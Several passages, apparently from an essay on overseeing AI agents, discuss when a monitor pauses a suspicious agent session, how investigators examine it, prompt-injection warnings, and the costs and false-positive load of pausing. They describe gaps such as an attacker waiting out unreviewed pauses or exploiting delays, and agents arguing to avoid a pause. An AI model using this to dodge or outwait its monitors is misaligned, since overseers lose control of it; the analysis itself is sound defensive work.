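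The pause and the investigation can also use different evidence. The pause has to happen quickly and should depend only on what the agent did, so that the agent can't avoid it by arguing. Investigators have time to read the agent's reasoning, question it and rerun it with edited evidence, and they can treat its explanations with suspicion.

Auto mode already has some of these features. It refuses individual actions and calls in the user when refusals accumulate. It also scans what the agent reads for signs of prompt injection, and when it finds some, it adds a warning and lets the agent continue. Similarly, when one agent delegates work to another and the second agent's history looks suspicious, the first agent still receives the results, with a warning attached.

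A pause does little harm only if the company can undo it. Pausing an agent while it edits a test delays the work by a few minutes, but pausing it halfway through moving a live database could leave customers without service. If that outage raised *C* from $50 to $20,000, the threshold would rise from 0.05% to 17%. The monitor could instead let the agent reach a safe stopping point, or block only the suspicious action, as long as the delay doesn't give an attacker what it needs.

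A company also has to investigate sessions as fast as it pauses them. If it runs a million sessions a day with a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000, it would pause about 7,000 healthy sessions a week. If its staff can read 50 of those, software has to clear the other 6,950, and the software's errors then matter more than the trigger's. The company must also decide what happens to a session that nobody has reviewed by the end of the day. Resuming it automatically would let an attacker continue just by waiting, while keeping it paused would add to the $50 cost of the stop every hour.
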